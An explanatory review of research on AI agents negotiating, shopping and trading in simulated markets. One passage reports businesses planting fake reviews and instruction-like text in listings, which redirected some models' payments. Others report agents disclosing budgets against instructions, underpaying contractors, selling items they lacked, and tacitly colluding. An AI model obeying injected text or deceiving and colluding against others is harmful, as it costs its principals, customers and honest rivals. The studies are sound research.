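Zhu and colleagues report that a seller using GPT-3.5 earned 14% less revenue, but its profit would fall by a larger percentage. For a product with a retail price of $100 and a wholesale cost of $75, the discounts in the table imply that two DeepSeek-R1 agents would agree on about $94, giving the seller a profit of $19. A GPT-3.5 seller would accept about $83, for a profit of $8. The seller would lose $11, more than half its profit, and the buyer would gain that amount.

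Bargaining also improved with size within one family of models. The researchers compared six versions of Qwen2.5, ranging from half a billion to 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Larger versions got lower prices as buyers and higher prices as sellers.

Some agents made deals they should have refused. If a product costs the seller $75 and is worth no more than the buyer's $60 budget, any sale leaves the pair at least $15 worse off in total. As a seller, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 accepted a price below cost in almost 18.5% of negotiations at the lowest budget. As a buyer, it exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases overall, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1.

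The best negotiator, o3, exceeded its budget more often than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, in 2.7% of cases versus 0.4%. A principal can prevent this without a better model by using ordinary software to block any payment above a limit, much as a fixed rule kept Gode and Sunder's random traders from taking a loss.

A spending limit doesn't prevent every kind of overpayment, however. Some sellers asked buyers for their budgets, and many buyers told them, despite instructions not to reveal this unless necessary. The sellers then asked for prices near that budget, and some buyers paid more than the retail price. Buyers with high budgets also settled early. The average discount varied by almost nine percentage points across budgets. A principal could set its agent's limit below what it is willing to pay, but would then miss some worthwhile deals.

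Other negotiations wasted effort without moving any money between the principals. Weak buyers sometimes kept asking for a discount after the seller had named its final price, until they ran out of rounds. Both principals may still have to pay the model supplier for these conversations.

### Equal models and unequal shares

Newer models also bargain very differently from one another. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that were available in late 2025. In the main game, an item cost the seller 40 units and was worth 60 to the buyer, so every deal created a surplus of 20. Each model played 20 games in each role against every model, including itself.

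Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to get more than its opponents both as a buyer and as a seller. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the second-best seller but a poor buyer. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles, although it scores close to GPT-4.1 on general benchmarks. Someone who chose an agent by those benchmarks could therefore pick a weak negotiator.

The differences were larger in a game where one agent proposes how to divide a pot of 100 units, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Gemini 2.5 Pro took an average of 83 units when it made the proposals to GPT-4.1 mini. In a third game, the agents exchanged goods, and Ríos and colleagues scored them by how many items they gained. Gemini 2.5 Pro again did best when it moved first. But this scoring can't show mutual benefit, because every item one agent gains is one the other loses.

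Two sides using the same model did not split the surplus evenly. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 bargained with itself, the seller got more of the surplus when the gap between cost and value was below about 50 units, and the buyer got more above that. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the switch came at about 65 units. In Liang and Xu's supply negotiations, too, the buyer's share depended heavily on which company's models both sides used.

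One reason may be that these agents tend to open with round numbers. Sellers with quite different costs often began at 50 or another multiple of five. If the price stays at 50 and the buyer values the item at 70, a seller with a cost of 22 gets 58% of the surplus and a seller with a cost of 38 gets 38%, largely regardless of how well either bargains.

Opening prices also closely predicted final prices. Ríos and colleagues measured where each price fell between the seller's cost and the buyer's value in 100 games. The correlation between opening and final positions was 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 1 would mean that the games ranked in the same order on both. The researchers interpret this as anchoring, the tendency for a first number to pull later ones toward it.

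Some of that correlation is built into the measurement, though. If every game opened at 50 and closed at 48, both positions would still rise and fall together as costs and values changed, and the correlation would be close to 1. A better test would assign opening prices at random and measure how much the final prices change.

If most people used one model, its biases could affect a whole market. If the model favoured sellers, consumers, who mostly buy, would lose on almost every deal, while someone who buys and sells equally often would lose little. The model's supplier might not have intended this, and nobody would see a difference in quality between the two sides' agents.

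### Larger gains or larger shares

Most differences between these agents affected who got the surplus rather than its size. Liang and Xu's agents secured nearly all the possible surplus, which left little for better bargaining to add. Better agents can still increase the total by closing more worthwhile deals, refusing harmful ones, and finding things that suit their principals.

But an agent that is better for its principal can also shrink the total gains from trade. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, o3 negotiated excellent prices but completed fewer deals than average. As a seller, GPT-4o-mini made the highest profit per sale but lost so many sales that its total profit suffered. GPT-4.1 best balanced good prices with completed deals, and earned 13.3 times as much in total as GPT-3.5.

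For example, a seller's deals might each create a $20 surplus to split with the buyer. A tough agent that takes $18 but completes only 60% of its negotiations would earn the seller an average of $10.80 per negotiation. A milder agent that takes $11 and completes 95% would earn $10.45. The seller would choose the tough agent for the extra 35 cents, but buyers' average gain would fall from $8.55 to $1.20 and the combined gain from $19 to $12.

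When both sides can buy the same model, competition may move the gains to its supplier. In the earlier table, two Haiku agents would trade one item for $20. If Opus costs each side $1 more per deal, a seller who upgrades alone gets $2.68 more and keeps $1.68 after paying for the upgrade. The buyer then has a reason to upgrade too, since doing so cuts the price from $22.68 to $20.23. They then trade at almost the original price, and the supplier collects an extra $2. Trading firms face the same problem when they pay for faster connections. The upgrade would benefit the two sides together only if better agents also found more than $2 of new value per deal. Strong competition between suppliers would return most of any rent in that $2 to the people trading.

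Equal access also doesn't guarantee that both sides will use equally good agents. Against a strong opponent, replacing GPT-3.5 with DeepSeek-R1 was worth about 3% of the retail price to a buyer and 11% to a seller. If the stronger model cost 50 cents more per negotiation, it would pay for itself on items priced above about $16 for buyers and about $4.50 for sellers. On a $10 item, the seller would therefore have reason to use the stronger model, while the buyer would do better with the weaker one. But in Project Deal, the better model was worth nearly the same to buyers and sellers, so this imbalance may be specific to shops with a posted retail price. The imbalance would also shrink if models became cheaper.

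A shop also has the advantage of experience, which its customers can't get just by renting the same model. It may negotiate over the same product thousands of times and learn which offers buyers accept, while most customers buy that product once. An operator that worked for many buyers could pool their experience and bargain on more equal terms.

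## Experiments with whole marketplaces of agents

Most bargaining experiments begin after a buyer and a seller have found each other. In a real market, an agent also has to decide whom to contact, decide when to stop searching, and check what it receives. Three sets of experiments cover more of these steps, and in each, how the gains are divided depends on more than bargaining skill.

### Searching and buying in Magentic Marketplace

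*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft built, in which 100 customers and 300 businesses each have an agent. Customers' agents can search listings, send messages and pay, while businesses' agents can answer questions and send priced offers. In the main scenario, customers order Mexican food. One customer might want flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music, and the agent has to ask restaurants about prices and amenities.

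An order that meets all the customer's requirements is worth twice the average price of the items, and any other order is worth nothing. If the items cost $10 on average, a suitable order is worth $20. A customer who pays $9 for it gains $11, and one who pays $11 gains $9. A customer who requires live music and pays $9 at a restaurant without it loses $9.

The experiment's main measure is consumer welfare, the sum of these gains and losses. Unlike total surplus, it rises whenever a customer pays less. Restaurants have no costs in this market, so a suitable order always creates $20 of total surplus and an unsuitable one creates none.

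Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, an online summary of the experiment, gives approximate figures for different numbers of search results. The best possible welfare was about 2,200.

| Customers' model | Welfare with 3 search results | Welfare with 100 search results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,000 | 1,100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 |
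| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 |

Every model did worse with more choice. Higher prices can't explain the largest falls, because a customer who paid 20% above the average price would still gain $8 on the $10 order. Claude Sonnet 4's customers must therefore often have bought something unsuitable or nothing at all. Microsoft found that this model frequently contacted businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in this test, so its result probably understates its ability.

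Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. The exception, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sent more than 100 messages per customer, but its customers still did worse than when the search returned three results. Bansal and colleagues suggest that contacting more unsuitable businesses makes a poor offer more likely to arrive early. An agent that writes to ten restaurants, three of them suitable, and accepts the first offer has a 30% chance of a suitable meal if all ten are equally likely to reply first.

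When agents were given the three best matches instead of having to search, several models came close to the best possible welfare. Whoever runs the search therefore has a lot of influence over how much value the market creates.

Some businesses also tried to manipulate the customers' agents through their listings. They claimed fake awards, invented reviews, warned of food poisoning at competing restaurants, or inserted text that looked like instructions to the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, though the strongest fake instructions had some effect on Gemini. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, fake instructions could redirect all payments to the manipulative business. Manipulative text costs almost nothing to write, so the income it brings in is nearly all rent, taken from honest competitors and sometimes from customers.

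### Accepting the first offer

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether agents favoured the first business to send an offer. The table shows how often each model chose the first, second or third offer it received.

| Customers' model | First offer | Second offer | Third offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
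| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

The weakest measured preference for the first offer was GPT-4.1's when hiring contractors. It chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. The reported overall advantage of replying first was 10- to 30-fold.

The size of that advantage is uncertain. All the percentages are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each model made only about 15 choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would then have chosen the first offer 14 times and the third once. If one of those 14 purchases had gone to the third business instead, the ratio would have fallen from 14 to 6.5. But the preference for the first offer is clear, because an agent choosing at random among three offers would pick the first at least 12 times in only about one of every 3,500 sets of 15 choices.

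These rates don't measure how much the customers lost. Someone who buys the first of three identical meals loses nothing and saves a little time. Taking the first offer hurts the customer when a later one is cheaper or more suitable.

It also gives businesses a reason to compete on speed. The London races needed an exchange that processed orders one at a time, whereas here the customer's agent creates a queue by accepting whatever arrives first. Suppose two agencies can each translate a contract at a cost of $150. One replies in two seconds and asks for $200, while the other takes ten seconds and asks for $180. If 90% of clients' agents accept the first offer and the rest choose the cheaper one, the agencies earn the following average profits per request:

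- Fast agency: 0.9 × (200 − 150) = $45
- Slow agency: 0.1 × (180 − 150) = $3

The slow agency would win no extra clients by cutting its price further. If it replied first, it would win every client at $180 and earn $30 per request, so it could afford to spend up to $27 per request on speed. It could reply faster by using a smaller model, adding computing power, or sending a standard offer before its agent had properly read the request. Sending a standard offer that early could make the translation worse.

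A client can remove this advantage with the kind of deadline described earlier, by telling an agent to collect offers for a minute before choosing. Unlike an investor on a stock exchange, the client doesn't need anyone else to change the rules.

### Evidence from newer models

Experiments published in 2026 have tested related habits in newer models without rerunning the whole marketplace. Several looked at the order in which options appear on a page. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models thousands of choices between New York hotels. Five models, all small or weak, chose the first-listed hotel at least 88% of the time, while the other 23 responded to the hotels' features. Among those 23, the average price of the chosen hotels ranged from $247 a night for GPT-5.4 to $393 for Phi-4 Mini on the same tasks. Hotels' income could therefore depend on which model their guests use.

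Other tests found stronger effects. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), agents chose between software tools with identical listings. With one model, the first-listed tool's share was about 72 percentage points higher, while Claude favoured the second-listed one. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) also reports that AI shoppers strongly prefer options shown first. A platform could sell the best positions to sellers, much as exchanges sell fast access. But an agent that sees every option at once faces a different decision from one that must accept an offer now or wait for another.

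*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a seller with one item and several possible buyers, each with a secret budget. All the buyers make an opening offer, but the seller cannot send enough messages to bargain fully with everyone. Leading models tended to concentrate on the highest early bid instead of checking whether another buyer could pay more. For example, if one buyer opens at $70 with a budget of $75 and another opens at $60 with a budget of $100, a seller who bargains only with the first can get at most $75.

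Liu and colleagues then trained a model with rewards based on its profit, and it learned to question more buyers before settling. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that accepting early offers might reflect a deeper limitation in how language models handle decisions over time. The training result makes that less likely, although the sellers in Liu's study favoured high early bids rather than the first bid to arrive.

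Newer models may also bargain for longer without getting much more. In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, agents tried to buy a product from a seller whose opening price was always above the buyer's limit. Nearly all negotiations ended in a deal, but the buyers kept almost none of the surplus. GPT-4.1 usually made little effort, while GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash bargained diligently in about 90% of cases and still got poor prices. Explicit instructions to work hard for the buyer raised GPT-5.4's share by only 12 percentage points.

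The seller in those tests always used Gemini 3 Flash and made the first offer, so the result could reflect the seller's model, its role or the advantage of opening. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) provides some evidence that opening is an advantage. In its simulated trading market, the first offer influenced the opening offers of traders on the other side, even though they didn't have to match or improve on it. Going first can therefore benefit an agent even when the other agent doesn't accept immediately.

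### Trading work in Diagon

In *Diagon*, agents buy work whose quality they have to judge for themselves, whereas buyers in Magentic Marketplace know what a suitable meal is worth. *Diagon*'s market has 25 agents, one for each combination of five models and five skills, such as coding or data science. The models, which include GPT-5.4 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, are small or inexpensive. All agents start with the same amount of money.

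An agent can't perform its own principal's tasks, so it has to hire another agent. It chooses a contractor from sealed bids, inspects the finished work and decides how much to pay, from half the agreed price to all of it. The tasks are real exercises from established tests of AI systems, and the contractor pays for the computing power it uses. Contracts cover batches of ten tasks, with a reward of

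10 × 5 × reference cost / success rate

where the reference cost is what a baseline model spends on one task. If that is 10 cents and the success rate is 50%, the reward for the batch is $10. Suppose a contractor bids $4 and spends $1.30 on computing power. If the hiring agent pays in full, the contractor keeps $2.70 and the hiring agent keeps $6, less its own small computing costs. If it pays only half, the contractor keeps 70 cents.

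Over 24 rounds of trading, the surplus per completed task was 1.58 times what agents achieved by doing their own work. Surplus per dollar of computing power was 1.55 times as high, so the cost per task must have been almost the same. The extra surplus therefore came from better work, which makes sense because an agent with a data task could hire a data specialist. These ratios cover only completed tasks, and the value of better work depends on the rule that sets rewards at several times the reference cost.

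Payment was less reliable than the work. Contractors received less than 95% of the agreed price for 14% of adequate work (scoring at least 0.5 out of 1). Hiring agents recognised excellent work and obvious failures, but payment for work scoring between 0 and 0.5 correlated only weakly with quality (0.16). Underpayment moves money from the contractor to the hiring agent, and could eventually reduce the surplus if good contractors raise their bids or leave.

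Agents that paid a larger share of the agreed price tended to end up richer (correlation of 0.44). A reputation for paying well may have attracted better contractors, but agents that were already doing well may also have been more generous. Telling agents to be honest or cooperative did not consistently reduce payment problems.

The largest change in behaviour came from showing agents which model their trading partners used. Trade between model families fell sharply, but quality and wealth did not improve as hoped. Each family included one specialist in every skill, so agents could still find the right kind of contractor within their own family. In a market where one supplier's model was much more common than the others, the same preference for trading within the family would leave users of rare models with few partners, giving people a reason to choose the common one.

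### Replacing the poorest agent

At the end of the experiment, the Gini coefficient for wealth was 0.33 in the market and 0.42 among agents working alone. Trade could plausibly reduce inequality because an agent that lacks the skills for its own tasks can pay another agent to do them and still keep part of the reward.

But the market also removes the poorest agent every six rounds and adds a copy of the richest, with the same model and skills. These replacements can lower the Gini coefficient even if nobody trades. The following calculation starts with 25 agents holding $1, $2 and so on up to $25. Each replacement swaps the poorest agent for one with $13, the original average.

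| How wealth is counted | At the start | After one replacement | After three replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| By agent | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| By owner, if the richest agent's owner also owns the copies | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.41 |

Three replacements lower the coefficient for agents by 0.08, almost as much as the difference between 0.33 and 0.42. At least three replacements would occur in 24 rounds. The effect would be smaller if the copies started with less money, and nearly the same if they started with as much as the richest agent.

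The second row counts the owners of removed agents as having nothing. By this count, the same replacements make wealth much less equal, because one owner collects several successful agents. An operator in a real market would make similar replacements by shutting down unprofitable agents and copying profitable ones.

The comparison between 0.33 and 0.42 would be fairer if the replacement rule also applied to agents working alone, but *Diagon* doesn't specify whether it did. A run without replacements, or one that counted each original agent and its copies as a single owner, would show how much of the difference comes from trade.

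*Diagon* also tested a harsher rule that replaced three agents every three rounds, six times the normal rate. Both the quality of work and the agents' wealth fell. Under the normal rule, the trading network became less concentrated over time as more pairs of agents traded, although many agents returned to partners they already knew.

### Finding value and capturing it

An agent that knows what a trade is worth to the other side can find a better deal for both, or demand more for itself. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects by varying how much ten recent models knew about one another. At the lowest level, each agent knew only its own values or costs. At the middle level, it usually also knew the order of the others' values but not the amounts. At the highest level, it knew everyone's exact figures.

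In one game, two agents exchange goods. Suppose A has two units of X and one of Y, while B has one of X and two of Y. Each unit of X is worth 45 to A and 95 to B, and each unit of Y is worth 55 to A and 5 to B. If A gives two units of X for two of Y, A gains 20 and B gains 180, for a total of 200. If A gives only one unit of X for two of Y, A gains 65 and B gains 85, for a total of 150.

A prefers the second trade, although it wastes a quarter of the possible surplus. An agent that knows only that B prefers X can easily find the first trade, but can't be sure that B would accept the second. If the agent knows the exact values, it can calculate that B would still gain from the second trade.

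Exact values can also prevent trades. In the auction game, three buyers and three sellers each submit one price without seeing the others'. The auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest ask, then the next highest with the next lowest. Each pair trades at the midpoint of its two prices, and the auction stops at the first pair whose bid is below the ask. The table shows an invented example.

| Pair | Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Possible gain | Bid and ask when agents know only the order | Bid and ask when agents know exact values |
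|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 | $20 | $70 | $80, $28 | $45, $43 |
| 2 | $70 | $30 | $40 | $62, $38 | $42, $55 |
| 3 | $60 | $40 | $20 | $54, $48 | $41, $58 |

When the agents know only the order of the values, all three pairs trade and create $130 of surplus. When they know the exact values, each side asks for more of the gain. The first pair still trades, but the second buyer offers $42 and the second seller wants $55, although any price between $30 and $70 would leave both better off. The agents are paired correctly but ask for too much, so the auction stops there with $70, or 54% of the possible surplus.

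Erdogan and colleagues found the same pattern in their auctions. With exact values, sellers asked for more above their costs under all ten models, and buyers bid further below their values under nine. The prices still matched the right buyers and sellers, and those pairs could have produced more than 99% of the possible surplus. The losses were greatest where each trade had a lot of surplus to divide.

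| Game | Model | Surplus achieved when agents knew only the order | Surplus achieved with exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Auction | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Exchange of goods | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Exchange of goods | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
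| Exchange of goods | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Exchange of goods | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |

Only Gemini 3.7 Flash did better with exact values in the auctions, but GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 did better with them when exchanging goods. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 had been missing more than a quarter of the possible surplus, so they had much more room to improve than models that were already achieving 97% of it. Harder problems also left more room for improvement. When the agents had ten kinds of goods to exchange instead of two, exact values increased the surplus for nine of the ten models.

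Gode and Sunder's random traders, which had no strategy, captured about 99% of the surplus, far more than Claude Opus 5.5 did with full information. But the random traders could keep submitting new prices, while the auctions with Claude had only one round. Some of the lost trades would probably happen if the agents could try again.

### Information and the division of the surplus

Knowing exact values also increased the advantage of making the first offer, at least in short negotiations. Erdogan and colleagues let a buyer and a seller bargain over one item with a limit of two messages, so the first agent could make an offer and the second could only accept or refuse. When GPT-5.1 agents knew only that a profitable price existed, sellers got an average of 69% of the surplus in completed deals if they made the offer and 27% if they responded. When the agents knew the exact values, those shares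 were 97% and 0.4%.

A longer conversation gave the responding side more power. With six messages and exact values, GPT-5.1 sellers got 75% of the surplus when they started and 33% when they responded, but Grok 4.7 sellers still got 99% when they started. A platform can therefore move much of the surplus from one side to the other without charging a fee, by deciding who makes the first offer or how many messages the agents may send.

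Private information has a similar effect when only one side has it. In a smaller set of auctions with four models, giving exact values only to sellers raised the sellers' share, and giving them only to buyers lowered it. An operator with detailed records of its customers could gain in the same way.

In one arrangement, a third agent received the exact values and proposed an exchange that would maximise the total gain, and both sides were free to refuse. This avoided a dispute over the values, and the result was close to the best possible for the four models tested. However, the third agent had no share of its own to increase, and a platform that earned fees from one side might be less neutral.

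These results come from small games with known values and one-off encounters. All the models used low reasoning effort, and the reported uncertainty reflects differences between markets, not how much a model's answers would vary in repeated runs of the same market. The effect does not depend on all agents using the same model. When Erdogan and colleagues mixed different models, exact values still lowered the surplus in auctions for all six combinations, by 5 to 15 percentage points.

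### Capital, ownership and time

Of the three sets of experiments, only *Diagon* measures how wealth is spread across a whole market, and its replacement rule makes the result hard to interpret. Bansal and colleagues report customers' gains but not how sales were divided among the 300 businesses. Their first-offer results suggest that a consistently fast business could win most of the trade it competes for. Erdogan and colleagues measure each side's share of a deal. These shares can be very unequal even if no operator has a large share of the market.

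None of the three experiments tests the effect of unequal capital. *Diagon* gives every agent the same starting balance, and the other two have no capital that agents can accumulate and reuse. *Diagon*'s market removes the poorest agent, so an agent that started with more money might survive early losses that would eliminate a competitor whose work was just as good.

These experiments also treat each agent as independent, although one operator could run many. This matters especially when customers accept the first offer. If three equally fast restaurants have one agent each, each restaurant has a one-in-three chance of replying first. If one restaurant registers ten agents while the others keep one each, its chance rises to 10 in 12, or 83%, without the restaurant becoming faster, cheaper or better. A platform could prevent this by accepting one offer per owner, but only if it knew who owned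 each agent.

The experiments are also short. In the earlier yard-sale example with an advantage for the richer trader, the leader's share grew by about 1% a day. Growth of 1% a round would raise a 4% share to only about 5% after 24 rounds, which would be hard to notice in a market of 25 agents. After 200 rounds, it would reach almost 30%, ignoring the slowdown that the model predicts for large shares.

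Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran longer simulations in *BazaarBench*, with markets of 100 agents trading second-hand goods for 30 simulated days. They then gave 20 of the agents new models or instructions and continued for another week. The agents kept their possessions and trading histories throughout. Even under ordinary instructions, all five models tested sometimes tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer.

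When the 20 agents were told to exploit other traders, their average earnings rose from $20 to $33 a week. Most of the increase came from selling items they didn't have. These agents shared a model and instructions, as one operator's agents might, but didn't pool their money or divide up customers. Wang and colleagues designed the experiment to study unsafe behaviour, so it shows how dishonest agents can take money from others but not whether wealth becomes more concentrated over a longer period.

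## Experiments in which AI agents trade financial assets

Someone who needs a contract translated knows roughly what the translation is worth to them, but the value of a share depends on facts that other traders may know better. An agent that can infer those facts from other traders' orders therefore has an advantage that the earlier marketplace experiments did not measure. Robinhood, a large American retail broker, announced in May 2026 that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts (Galanis, 2026, *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*).

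### Reading other traders' orders

Galanis gave three language-model agents £1,000 each to trade on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a company's profits would exceed a target. The answer depended on three facts, and each agent knew only one or two of them. The agents took turns in a fixed order for three, six or nine rounds. A program used a formula to quote prices and took the other side of every trade.

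A winning share paid £1 and a losing one paid nothing. Under the formula, an agent that moves the price of the winning share from p to p′ makes a profit of

£100 × ln(p′/p)

Agents therefore earn money by moving the price toward the truth and lose money by moving it away. Suppose all three facts are true, and the answer is yes if at least two of them are. The first agent knows one true fact, puts the chance of a yes at 75%, and buys until the price reaches 0.75. The second agent can infer the first agent's fact from that price, add its own, and buy until the price is almost 1. The last column shows what happens if the second agent misreads the situation and sells instead.

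| Agent | If nobody errs | If the second agent errs |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 to 0.75: +£41 | 0.50 to 0.75: +£41 |
| Second | 0.75 to 1.00: +£29 | 0.75 to 0.30: −£92 |
| Third | no change: £0 | 0.30 to 1.00: +£120 |

The agents make £69 between them in both cases, because their total profit depends only on the first and last prices.

Across 1,772 markets run in January 2026 with eight models, agents that traded first lost an average of £58, those that traded second lost £100, and those that traded third made £20. Only Gemini 3 Flash, which scored highest of the eight on an index of general ability, made money on average.

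Even with perfect reasoning, the agent that went third would have earned £52, compared with £14 for the second and £9 for the first. In one of the four versions of the game, the third agent could work out the answer from its own fact alone. The observed gap between second and third position is highly significant if every market counts as separate evidence, but only marginally significant (p = 0.076) after accounting for the same 12 teams playing all the markets.

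Still, the result limits the claim that the first mover wins. Speed mattered in the London races because every fast firm had the same news and only one could trade at the old price. In short negotiations, the first offer often decided how the surplus was divided. In this experiment, each agent held different information and the pricing program would always trade, so an agent lost nothing by waiting for others to reveal what they knew or make mistakes it could correct. Waiting can therefore be profitable when traders learn from one another's trades.

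### Better agents and better rivals

Each extra point on the ability index, which ran from 7 to 46 for these models, was associated with £14.08 more profit for an agent, and each extra point in its team's average with £11.02 less. An agent that improves by one point also raises its team's average by a third of a point, so it gains about £10.41 while each of its two rivals loses £3.67. About 70% of its gain therefore comes from the rivals. If all three improve by a point, each gains only about £3.06. These estimates are based on little variation within teams, because only four of the 12 teams mixed different models.

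The traders' losses went to whoever funded the pricing program. An organiser who sets up such a market expects to pay for accurate prices, in this case about £75 per market. But the agents lost an average of £46 each, so the organiser would have collected about £138 and often received a worse forecast. A few disastrous markets account for much of this loss. In the typical market, the winning share ended at about 0.91.

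Galanis repeated the experiment in April 2026 with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models got close to the right price in every market of the second-easiest version, compared with 69% for the earlier models. In the hardest version they succeeded only 17% of the time, about as often as the earlier models, but they made far fewer confident errors. Two-thirds of those markets ended near 0.50. If such a market also started at 0.50, any profit one agent made came almost entirely from the other agents' losses.

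Profits in human markets of this kind can be very unequal. Galanis cites a study of real prediction markets with the same pricing formula, in which a small minority of informed participants earned the profits that theory predicts for informed traders.

### Programs that learn to hold back

Traders with the same information advantage can earn more by using it sparingly. Suppose two traders know that a share is worth $12 more than its current price, every share they buy raises the price by 1 cent, and both pay the final price.

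| Shares bought by A and B | Price rise | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 and 400 | $8 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| 300 and 300 | $6 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| 400 and 300 | $7 | $2,000 | $1,500 |

The first row is the competitive outcome, in which neither trader could do better by changing only its own order. The second row is what a single owner of both traders would choose. This outcome is hard to sustain because each trader can make an extra $200 by buying 400 shares while the other buys 300.

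*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tested whether programs could learn to hold back without communicating. The programs used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, records the profits and increasingly repeats the most profitable ones. They were much simpler than language models. Each kept a table estimating the value of every order size in every situation it could recognise, and after each trade it moved one entry 1% of the way toward the latest result.

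Two such programs traded a new asset in each period, knowing its true value. The other participants were a market maker, noise traders who bought and sold at random, and investors who responded to the price but ignored news. The programs made more than the competitive profit in every type of market tested. In the main case with little noise, they made about 10% more, three-quarters of the way from the competitive profit to the profit a single owner of both programs would make.

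When prices were informative, which required little random trading and many investors who ignored news, the programs sustained their extra profit by learning to punish aggressive trading. In those markets, an unusually large price move probably meant that the other program had traded aggressively. The programs learned to trade cautiously after moderate price moves and aggressively after large ones. In the example, two periods of punishment at 400 shares would cost each trader $400, more than the $200 gained by trading aggressively first. When Dou and colleagues stopped the programs from observing the previous price, the extra profit disappeared, which is strong evidence that it depended on this reaction.

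Shared learning errors produced the same result when prices were noisy or few investors ignored news. Suppose noise traders are equally likely to buy or sell 500 shares. If both programs buy 400, each loses $400 when the noise traders buy and makes $3,600 when they sell. If both buy 300, each makes $300 when the noise traders buy and $3,300 when they sell. A program that loses money on a few early large orders lowers its estimate of their value and stops placing them, so it never learns that it was unlucky. After a lucky gain, it repeats the order until more results correct its estimate. Both programs end up trading less than would be best for their own profits, but each benefits from the other's smaller orders. When the researchers forced one program to trade aggressively, the other did not react.

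The table shows who paid. Profits are in the model's own units, and the market maker broke even in every case.

| Type of market | How the programs held back | Profit of each program | Who lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little noise, many investors who ignore news | Punishment | 54 | Those investors: 108 |
| Much noise, many such investors | Learning errors | 54 | Those investors: 88; noise traders: 20 |
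| Extreme noise, many such investors | Learning errors | 54.5 | Noise traders: 125 (the investors gained 16) |
| Few such investors | Learning errors | 0.54 | Noise traders: 1.08 |

Most of these losses would have happened even if the programs had competed. If the 54 in the first row is 10% above the competitive level, each program would have made about 49 by competing, because it knew the asset's value. Holding back also made prices less informative and the market less liquid, which the table doesn't show.

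### The dispute over collusion

Dou and colleagues call both outcomes collusion. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, which Dou and colleagues say is absent. The distinction matters a great deal for the law, because antitrust enforcers look for communication or shared intent, but it matters less for the division of gains, because the investors lose the same amount either way. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) uses the more neutral term "pseudo-collusion" when traders reach a cooperative outcome through individually poor strategies and without punishment.

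Other researchers doubt that the apparent punishment is really punishment. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, describes an experiment with pricing programs in which undercutting a rival seemed to serve immediate profit more than cartel stability. *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024) reports a similar view, that high prices and apparent punishment both come from how these programs explore and how slowly they change. The hidden-price test partly answers this objection for Dou's markets, since it shows that the extra profit there required reacting to past prices.

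The effect may also be less common outside such experiments. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) found it difficult to reach an outcome in which all pricing programs made more than the competitive profit, contrary to earlier work. In Dou's main setting, the extra profit shrank as the number of programs rose from four to nine. The programs also needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods for their behavior to stabilize. At one trade a second, that would take about eight months to 1,600 years. Dou and colleagues note that firms train trading programs in simulated markets first, which makes long training feasible. But rival firms would not normally train their programs together, and a program that learned to trade cautiously against a copy of itself might meet an opponent that trades less cautiously.

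More capable programs could coordinate in other ways. Goldstein (2026), who co-wrote the paper, told a European Central Bank forum that in follow-up simulations, programs that plan ahead learned to push prices up together and then sell together, causing a bubble and a crash. Goldstein added that early theoretical work suggests people may still have an advantage over algorithms in many cases.

### Herds and the withdrawal of market makers

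Learning agents can also profit from predictable traders, and market makers then decide whether to absorb the resulting pressure or leave. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, 2026) models this in a pool that sets prices with a formula based on its reserves. Some traders buy after every price rise and sell after every fall. Profit-seeking agents can trade in the same direction as these traders and close the position one period later, trade against them, or stay out.

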